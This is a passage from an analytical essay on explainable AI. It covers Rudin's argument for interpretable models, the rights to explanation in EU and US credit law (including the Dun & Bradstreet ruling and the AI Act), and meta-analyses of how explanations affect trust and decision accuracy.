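A good average record can also hide rare but disastrous errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) considers an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thinks one sufficiently grave error can be enough reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, however good its overall record. In Durán's example, face-recognition software that almost always identifies the right suspect places an innocent person at a crime scene.

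The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software, which had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, failed. The new rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Durán replies to Humphreys that such errors happen when some evidence of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Engineers had not properly checked the old software against the new rocket's flight path, and a formal check would have found the fault. This reply defends reliabilism by making reliability harder to establish. It also means that a long record of success is weaker evidence when conditions have changed.

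In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) want to extend computational reliabilism in another way, arguing that nobody can assess a system's reliability without considering its users and the ethical stakes. If the assessment is to guide action, the people acting on it also need their own reasons, which typically requires institutions to divide up the work. For example, a nurse who can't validate a sepsis tool herself can still have good reason to trust the people who did.

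### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post hoc explanations are poor grounds for trust and concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. By an "explanation" she means a second model that mimics the black box. If the copy matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. A copy that matches it in only 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

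A model built to explain another may match all its predictions and still rely on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race among its factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern even if it depended on race only through those correlations. Researchers have since measured how often explanations of models are wrong in other ways.

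The argument about copies is strongest against methods like LIME, which build a substitute model. But LIME is only meant to be accurate near one case, so it could describe that case well without being able to replace the tool. A counterfactual such as "No alarm if lactate had been 1.9" isn't a copy, and it can be exactly true of a model with millions of parameters. Rudin instead objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the model's output with facts the model never received.

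Her preferred alternative to COMPAS fits in a few lines. A program called CORELS learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

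On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. A judge can also see what the short list leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

COMPAS is an easy model for a short list of rules to match, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts may not need a secret model, but it provides little evidence about whether a short list of rules can match a large neural network.

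To find such a list, CORELS solves a version of this problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible rule lists, *n* is the number of training cases and size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them without checking each one. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

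*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a principle of the field that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may well lead to distrust. A geriatrician who sees that the sepsis scorecard depends on fever ought to distrust it for her patients. But the limit Jacovi and Miller pointed out applies here too, since reading a model helps only people who know enough to judge it.

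### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin's reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields is the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given dataset, it contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

Here *f\** is the most accurate model and ε is the loss of accuracy that users would accept. $\mathcal{F}$ now covers models of all kinds. Because data are limited, many different models can fit them about equally well. Rudin suspects this is common, since very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. If the set of these models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simpler model can approximate closely, so it may include that simpler model too.

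A simple model that performs equally well is therefore likely but not guaranteed to exist, and Rudin herself includes the condition "if this theory holds". The number of equally good models depends on the data. A noisy problem such as predicting arrests allows many, but when a complex model solves a problem almost perfectly, there may be no rule list that performs as well.

The same argument creates a difficulty for those who favor testing. Two sepsis tools that are each right on 80 of 100 patients could disagree about as many as 40 of them, if they were never wrong about the same patient. They would have the same accuracy, but the hospital's choice between them would affect which patients get an alarm. Rudin sees the variety of models as an opportunity, because experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them.

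### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

London and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, and Rudin denies that this is usually necessary. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how well interpretable models perform. London's argument gives no reason to oppose either rule. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) challenges London on principle, defending the value of interpretability in medicine against the charge of "lethal prejudice". But much of the dispute depends on how much accuracy is lost.

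Rudin dismisses DARPA's notional graph of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as fictional. Her evidence comes mostly from *tabular* data, where each column means something by itself, like age or lactate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, and an interpretable model did just as well.

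In other results, interpretable models lose little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, but also found no sign that interpretable models were inherently easier to explain. This last finding is a bigger problem for Rudin's argument than the small difference in accuracy.

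Researchers are still improving interpretable models for tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and usually performed almost as well as black-box models. This supports Rudin's claim that the performance gap between interpretable and black-box models can be small, although it also suggests that the older interpretable models had room for improvement. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) extends interpretability to foundation models, large models that developers train once and reuse on many datasets. Its predictions depend explicitly on training examples, so a user can see which past cases influenced each prediction.

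Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting numbers, but no ranking held from one dataset to the next when the task was to sort cases into two classes, as a sepsis alarm does. So a hospital that tries one simple model and finds it inaccurate has not learned much about the others. Methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train. The study compares interpretable methods with one another, so it can't settle the dispute over black boxes.

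### Images and language

Rudin's case for simple models is harder to make for raw data, such as images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule list over pixels would be useless. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models may be larger for such data. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here, and propose building some interpretability into them.

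One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which it was built. But a person can see only that the network matched two throats, not why, so it is much less interpretable than a scorecard.

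This idea is even harder to apply to large language models. Unlike with a scorecard, nobody could follow the whole computation of a model that reads a patient's notes and writes an assessment. A hospital could instead give the language model a smaller task, for example finding the temperature and lactate readings in the notes, and let a scorecard calculate the risk. Staff could then check the readings against the chart. But they would lose anything else the language model might have found in the notes, which may be the reason for using one.

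Testing doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so it carries over to language models more easily. London's rule is still awkward to apply to them, because it limits a system to the tasks it has been shown to do well, and clinicians can ask a language model almost anything. A trial of how well it detects sepsis would provide very little evidence about the quality of its advice on antibiotics.

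## The view that explanations are owed to overseers and people affected, whatever they do for trust

Some lawyers, regulators and consumer groups think that people affected by an AI system's decisions, and people who oversee the system, are owed explanations even if these make them trust it less. Suppose a lender has good grounds for relying on a credit model because it predicted defaults well when tested on a million past loans. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses still wants to know what counted against her and what she can do about it, and she can't learn either from the test results. Overseers, such as a loan officer who signs off on the model's decisions or a regulator who investigates them, need explanations so that they can answer for a decision or stop it.

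By this standard, an explanation must give the applicant something she can act on, such as grounds for a successful complaint, whether it reassures her or makes her angry.

One defence of the duty to explain is that people need explanations to use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. On this view, an explanation is worth only as much as those rights are. Another defence is that giving reasons is a way of treating people with respect, so an explanation has some value even for an applicant who has no grounds to contest the decision. European courts have relied mainly on the first defence.

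### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan because its model gave her 570 points and the pass mark is 600. The model took off 40 points because she had moved house three times in two years, and 20 for an unpaid phone bill. She did move three times, but the phone bill belongs to someone else with the same name. She may need three things, and methods for explaining AI supply only one of them.

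The loan applicant needs to know why the model gave her the score it did. Feature attribution could show her the two deductions, and counterfactuals could show how many points each one took off. Without the phone bill she would have scored 590, still short of the pass mark, but without the moves she would have scored 610 and got the loan. If she knew only about the phone bill, she would probably get it corrected, apply again and fail again.

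She may also need to know *whether the reason was lawful and fair*, which even a perfectly accurate explanation can leave open. Suppose that recent immigrants move house more often than other people, and that moving hardly predicts who will repay. The 40-point deduction might then be unlawful discrimination. To find out, someone would have to compare refusals and repayments across thousands of applicants, and an explanation of one woman's score doesn't include that data. The bank would also have to justify counting house moves at all, and Miller's distinction between explaining and justifying implies that it could explain the score completely without doing so.

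Finally, she needs *a way to contest the decision*, with somewhere to send her evidence and a person at the bank who has the time and authority to change the result. She can ask the bank to correct the phone bill, which is an error in her record, but her moves are recorded correctly, so she has to argue that the bank shouldn't hold them against her.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski wrote in 2019 that what people must be able to see depends on which right they want to use. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision used. Her passage is quoted in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, Europe's umbrella group of consumer organisations.

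### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are relevant to the refused loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

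Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Neither Article 15 nor Article 22, which restricts such decisions, mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but don't create rights by themselves. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

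The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna replied that the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing new. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her.

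According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22, and they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and in plain language, however complex the processing is. It can't just send her the formula or a description of every step, because neither would be intelligible enough.

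An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The judges in Luxembourg suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, one that told CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The bank in the invented example could probably meet this standard by telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved.

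The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed her to have very good credit, which can't be why the phone company refused her. The court held that the agency must explain how it reached the result that counted against her. A post hoc explanation that sounded sensible but misdescribed the model would fail the same requirement, because it wouldn't describe what was "actually applied".

But CK can hardly tell whether a short, plain explanation is true. The ruling's answer on trade secrets partly deals with this by leaving some of the checking to an overseer who can see more than CK can. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the ruling, the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's law, which as a rule denied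 access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The word "solely" limits who has a right to an explanation. In 2023 the same court had ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But a bank whose loan officers really do weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22, and its applicants would then have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the score was produced.

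### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants in the United States to the specific reasons for the decision, which usually arrive in an *adverse-action notice*. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which cover only those based "solely" on automated processing.

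The woman in the example may still learn less from the notice than CK is entitled to know. The official sample form includes "length of residence" as a reason. She might receive that reason along with one about the phone bill, and not know that correcting the bill would still leave her ten points short. The Act also gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

Longo and colleagues note that banks find it harder to give stable and trustworthy explanations as they adopt AI, even with fairly transparent models. Instability is a practical problem for these notices. LIME, for example, relies on random samples, so two runs on the same application could rank the reasons differently, and the lender would have to choose which ranking to send.

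### What the AI Act adds for overseers

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the people who oversee AI. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, from *deployers*, who use it. A software company that sells a credit model is a provider, and a bank that uses the model is a deployer. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists credit assessment among these.

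Under *Article 13*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The loan officer benefits from this before the applicant does. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight. Providers must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can

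- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- "remain aware" that people tend to rely on its output automatically or too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and
- stop the system.

The Act calls the tendency to rely too much on a system's output *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into law, which its subtitle describes as an attempt "to de-bias human oversight". The Act only requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, which is much easier than making sure that they resist it. A loan officer with 60 files to clear by five o'clock may know about automation bias and still approve whatever the model recommends.

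The duties can also conflict. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools" to help people understand the output, but a tool that made every refusal look convincing would worsen the bias the loan officer is supposed to watch for. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

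### Explanations for the person affected, and when they start

Two provisions of the Act concern the applicant herself. Article 26(11), reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III is used in decisions about them. Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, then lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

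Article 86 applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can still apply when a loan officer is involved. It therefore covers some cases that the GDPR doesn't. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant who was refused automatically would normally use the GDPR instead.

Article 86 still covers only systems on the Annex III list, so a patient couldn't use it to ask about a sepsis tool that was high-risk only because it was a medical device. A bank might also tell the applicant very little, for example that a model produced a score, an officer considered it, and the score was the main element of the decision. BEUC argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should guide how courts read Article 86, partly because both laws use the word "meaningful". The argument is plausible, but the GDPR refers to the "logic involved"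 in the processing, whereas Article 86 refers to the system's "role".

Most of these duties did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The position for credit scoring was as follows.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
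|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Companies explain fully automated decisions, with a right to contest most of them | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers make systems transparent to deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers make human oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployers tell people that they use a high-risk system | Starts 2 December 2027 |
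| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but of doubtful use |

For medical devices and other products that EU safety law already covers, the postponed rules start on 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those that start in December 2027. The 2026 regulation also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit model that a bank uses today. An applicant who relied on Article 86 now could not be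 sure that it applied, and a bank that kept its old model unchanged might never have to give her an explanation under the Act.

### Contesting a decision takes more than an explanation

In section 3.9.3 of their manifesto, Longo and colleagues argue that transparency does little about the imbalance of power between, for example, an applicant and a bank, and that AI makes this imbalance worse. Knowing how a system got from inputs to output may not help people if the path was "logically correct but legally or ethically disputable", as the deduction for moving house might be. They argue that people also need systems of *contestability*, meaning working ways to challenge a decision, and that companies should provide *justifications* showing that a decision was correctly computed and free of discrimination, manipulation and other illegality or unfairness.

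Longo and colleagues think even these additions leave too much to the individual. A woman who wins her appeal gets her loan, but the model still takes 40 points off everyone else who has moved, and most of them never complain. Longo and colleagues see the imbalance of power as structural and linked to hidden discrimination, a lack of accountability and the poor representation of the people affected. They want those people, especially vulnerable ones, to help design AI systems and assess their impact, somewhat as workers in some companies take part in business decisions. A tenants' group might have told the bank before launch that poor people often move because their leases run out. The proposal is an attractive way to correct the imbalance, but it is vague about how much power participants would have, so a bank could consult a tenants' group and then ignore it.

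BEUC has more faith in individual complaints, provided that consumers can act on the explanations they get. It calls explanation the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress. It wants official guidelines to set out how a consumer would ask for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it suggested a breach, complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Companies would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to give reasons promptly if they refused a request for an explanation. BEUC also expects the threat of complaints to deter companies from using unfair criteria.

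That would help with the applicants who never complain, but only if authorities act on the complaints they get. An academic paper, *The Right to Explanation* (2025), criticises Article 86 for weak enforceability and accountability. As of July 2026, several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities meant to supervise AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

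### When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

An experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that people who received explanations challenged decisions less, which is surprising if explanations are meant to help people challenge decisions. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes how 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

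Both kinds of explanation raised trust. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the one about the recommendation. All three averages are above the scale's midpoint, so people still leaned towards appealing. The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a sense of fair treatment. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

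People who lose in court often suspect that nobody considered their case, and some appeal for that reason. An explanation that shows them the process was fair may save them the cost of a hopeless appeal. European law allows for this too. In another case that BEUC cites, the Court of Justice held that people should have enough information to decide whether there is any point in going to court.

Explanations may discourage people from making appeals they should make. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of each group appeals, which makes 50 appeals, 10 of them against wrong rulings. With explanations, the total falls to 35. If 18 of those are against wrong rulings, people have become much better at knowing when to appeal. If only 7 are, the explanations have discouraged justified and unjustified appeals alike. The average intention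 to appeal could fall by the same amount in both cases, so the published averages don't show which one occurred.

The general explanation of how the AI worked lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did, although it could tell them very little about whether their own ruling was right. It may have given them a fair reason to think better of the procedure. But the result also supports the worry, because it suggests that much of the effect comes from receiving any explanation.

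The rulings were imaginary, and people with a house or a child at stake might read an explanation much more suspiciously. To settle the matter, researchers would have to include rulings that contained a mistake and test whether the explanations helped people find it. For someone who thinks courts owe people explanations so that they can contest decisions, what matters is how many wrong rulings go unchallenged, and a rise in trust doesn't measure that.

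## Do explanations improve decisions, or mainly raise trust?

Experiments on explanations often contradict one another, partly because each tests a limited number of people on one or two tasks. A *meta-analysis* combines many studies into a single average, in which more precise studies usually count for more. Researchers have done separate meta-analyses of trust and of decisions. People tend to trust AI somewhat more when it is more explainable, but adding explanations to an AI's advice improves decisions very little, if at all.

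### The pooled evidence on trust

Atf and Lewis searched for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and pooled 90 studies from the 1,305 results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent link. This means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the differences in trust. Other things can matter much more. In a Vienna project that Atf and Lewis describe, people trusted a carbon-footprint tool mainly because researchers rather than a company had built it, and detailed explanations of the calculation made little difference.

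The exact estimate is 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. The narrow interval means the average is fairly precise, but the studies behind it differ a good deal. This *heterogeneity* is often reported as I², the share of the variation between results that chance alone doesn't explain, which is 78% here.

Atf and Lewis put the variance between studies at 0.009. This variance indicates how far apart the true correlations are, which a high I² does not. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The link could therefore range from almost absent to about twice the average, depending on the system.

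The paper is not a very solid basis for precise claims. Its abstract calls the correlation moderate, but its text classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. It reports the correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another. The second figure comes with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210, but its test statistic would imply an interval nearly three times as wide. These slips don't matter much, since every reported correlation rounds to 0.2.

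A bigger problem is that it isn't clear what went into the average. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but they also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation. They don't explain how they got correlations from these studies.

They also don't report how many studies randomly assigned some people to receive explanations. If a survey asks people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who simply like the system may rate it highly on both. The correlation would then be real, but adding an explanation might not raise anyone's trust. Experiments such as the one on imaginary court rulings show that explanations can raise trust, but the pooled figure is a poor guide to how much they usually raise it.

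### The pooled evidence on decisions

Haag's meta-analysis of decisions is more careful. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which scored people's choices as right or wrong. Haag included only studies that compared separate groups, because when the same people work under several conditions, what they learn in one could affect how they do in the next.

To compare different tasks, Haag uses the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). Suppose clinicians using the sepsis tool without explanations average 74 right decisions per 100 patients, and about two-thirds of them score between 64 and 84. The standard deviation is then 10, so a standardised difference of 0.1 means one more right decision per 100 patients. The last column of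 the table applies this scale to Haag's results.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval | Extra right decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.1 |
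| The same, examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.7 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

In the table, "AI alone" means people saw the AI's advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit in the top row seems to come from the advice itself, though subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 wouldn't give the exact share because the two comparisons use partly different studies. In the invented example of the hundred patients, the persuasive explanation added 4 right decisions and the discriminating one added 9. On this scale, these effects are 0.4 and 0.9, far larger than the average Haag found in real experiments.

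Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, the danger that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. For instance, some researchers didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, and some excluded participants after the experiment had begun. The average gain from explanations was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, but without them the overall gain drops to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero. The low-risk studies make a large average benefit unlikely, but they don't prove that explanations are useless, since their interval also includes 0.09.

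An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles. According to Haag, it found a similarly small, statistically insignificant gain over AI advice alone. Tripling the number of articles made the estimate more precise but did not reveal a larger effect.

Of the three types of explanation, only feature attribution produced a statistically significant gain, but this doesn't show that hospitals should choose it over the others. The differences between the types were well within what chance could produce, and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that either could turn out to be better. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type, though the meta-analysis didn't test this. Counterfactuals, for example, may be more useful for exploring how a system behaves than for sorting cases quickly.

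The comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of explanations, because some people in the "AI alone" groups saw the AI's confidence. But Fok and Weld note that in most papers, explanations were no better than simply displaying the AI's accuracy or confidence at helping people and AI together outperform either alone. A hospital that could get the same benefit from one number would have little reason to add a chart of forty inputs to improve decisions.

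### Doing better than the AI alone

A clinician can do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI would alone, as the clinician with the persuasive explanation did. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

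Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give both less attention. On explanations alone, Haag's evidence is stronger because it comes from comparing groups of people doing the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues had to compare results across experiments that differed in many other ways, with an I² of almost 98%, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

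Whether people or the AI did better alone was a much stronger predictor. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
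|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which advice to reject. The hypothesis is plausible. If it is right, explanations are least likely to help people and AI work well together when the AI is much better than its user, unless the explanations supply the knowledge the user lacks.

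*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases and no practice, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included *outcome feedback*, telling people the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination fell 0.31 short of the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it exceeded that benchmark by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is.

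This could explain why explanations have done so poorly in short experiments, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the interval around their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experimenters assigned feedback at random, so the tasks that came with feedback might be ones that suit human-AI teams better anyway. Feedback still appeared to help when Berger and colleagues controlled for other differences between the experiments, one at a time, but they accept that only new experiments can show whether it was the cause.

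Feedback has to be accurate and prompt for people to learn much from it. Clinicians may not get such feedback on sepsis alarms, so a hospital might do better to let them practise with the alarms on old records with known outcomes before using them on patients.

### Comparing the two averages

If half of the people in a study receive explanations and half don't, the correlation of 0.196 for trust is equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.40 on the scale that Haag uses. That is more than four times the 0.09 for decision performance, which might suggest that explanations mainly make people feel better about the AI.

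The evidence points that way, but the ratio means very little. Atf and Lewis's average may include surveys that didn't compare people given an explanation with people given none, in which case the conversion doesn't apply. The two meta-analyses also cover different studies. Trust ratings and accuracy are hard to compare even on a common scale, because accuracy in a short experiment depends partly on luck. Someone with a 75% chance of being right on each of 30 cases will score between about 67% and 83% two-thirds of the time. This luck widens the spread of scores, so any real improvement looks smaller once researchers divide it by the standard deviation.

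Experiments that measure trust and accuracy in the same people are a better test. Haag's collection includes a few, and they don't all fit the idea that explanations mainly raise trust. In a study by Ma and colleagues, explanations raised trust, while their effect on accuracy depended on the method. But in an experiment at an art festival, explanations helped visitors judge which mushrooms were safe to eat without changing how much they trusted the AI. In a study by Wang and Ding, explanations helped people predict product sales more accurately and led them to follow the AI more often, but people didn't report trusting it more.

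### How far the averages apply to high-stakes decisions

Few of the experiments resemble work on a hospital ward. Only two of Haag's 27 articles concern medical decisions, one on neurological diagnosis and the other on insulin doses. Seven include tasks about loans, credit ratings or whether defendants will break the law or their release terms. Such decisions are serious in real life, but no real borrower or defendant suffered if a participant was wrong. In the rest, participants did tasks such as spotting rotten strawberries, identifying bees or guessing which city a street photograph came from.

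*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments without pooling their results. Most took place online, and many used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of a working AI so that researchers could control how accurate the AI appeared. This makes sense for studying how people react to explanations, but an explanation a researcher wrote for a mock-up may be clearer than anything LIME would produce, or contain different mistakes.

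Reinhard and colleagues also found that experimenters mostly measure trust with questionnaires and acceptance of advice by people's behavior. They report some negative reactions, including an experiment in which explanations of how a whole system works made people doubt that the AI was consistent. That doubt is a failure only if the AI was in fact consistent, which an average trust rating doesn't measure.

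Averages can also hide harm. In one of the experiments that Haag pooled, people making lending decisions did worse with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone. In another, explanations led people judging online comments to miss more of the toxic ones. In the mushroom experiments, explanations helped. The effects may also be mixed in medicine. DHInsights (2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and laypeople judged skin lesions, and explanations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations.

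The results may still vary less than these examples suggest. I² for the added benefit of explanations was 50%. When Haag removed the five most extreme of 68 estimates, I² fell to 15% and the average gain stayed at about 0.1. This is only weak evidence of consistency, because removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike. Still, large benefits in half the studies don't seem to be cancelling out large harms in the other half.

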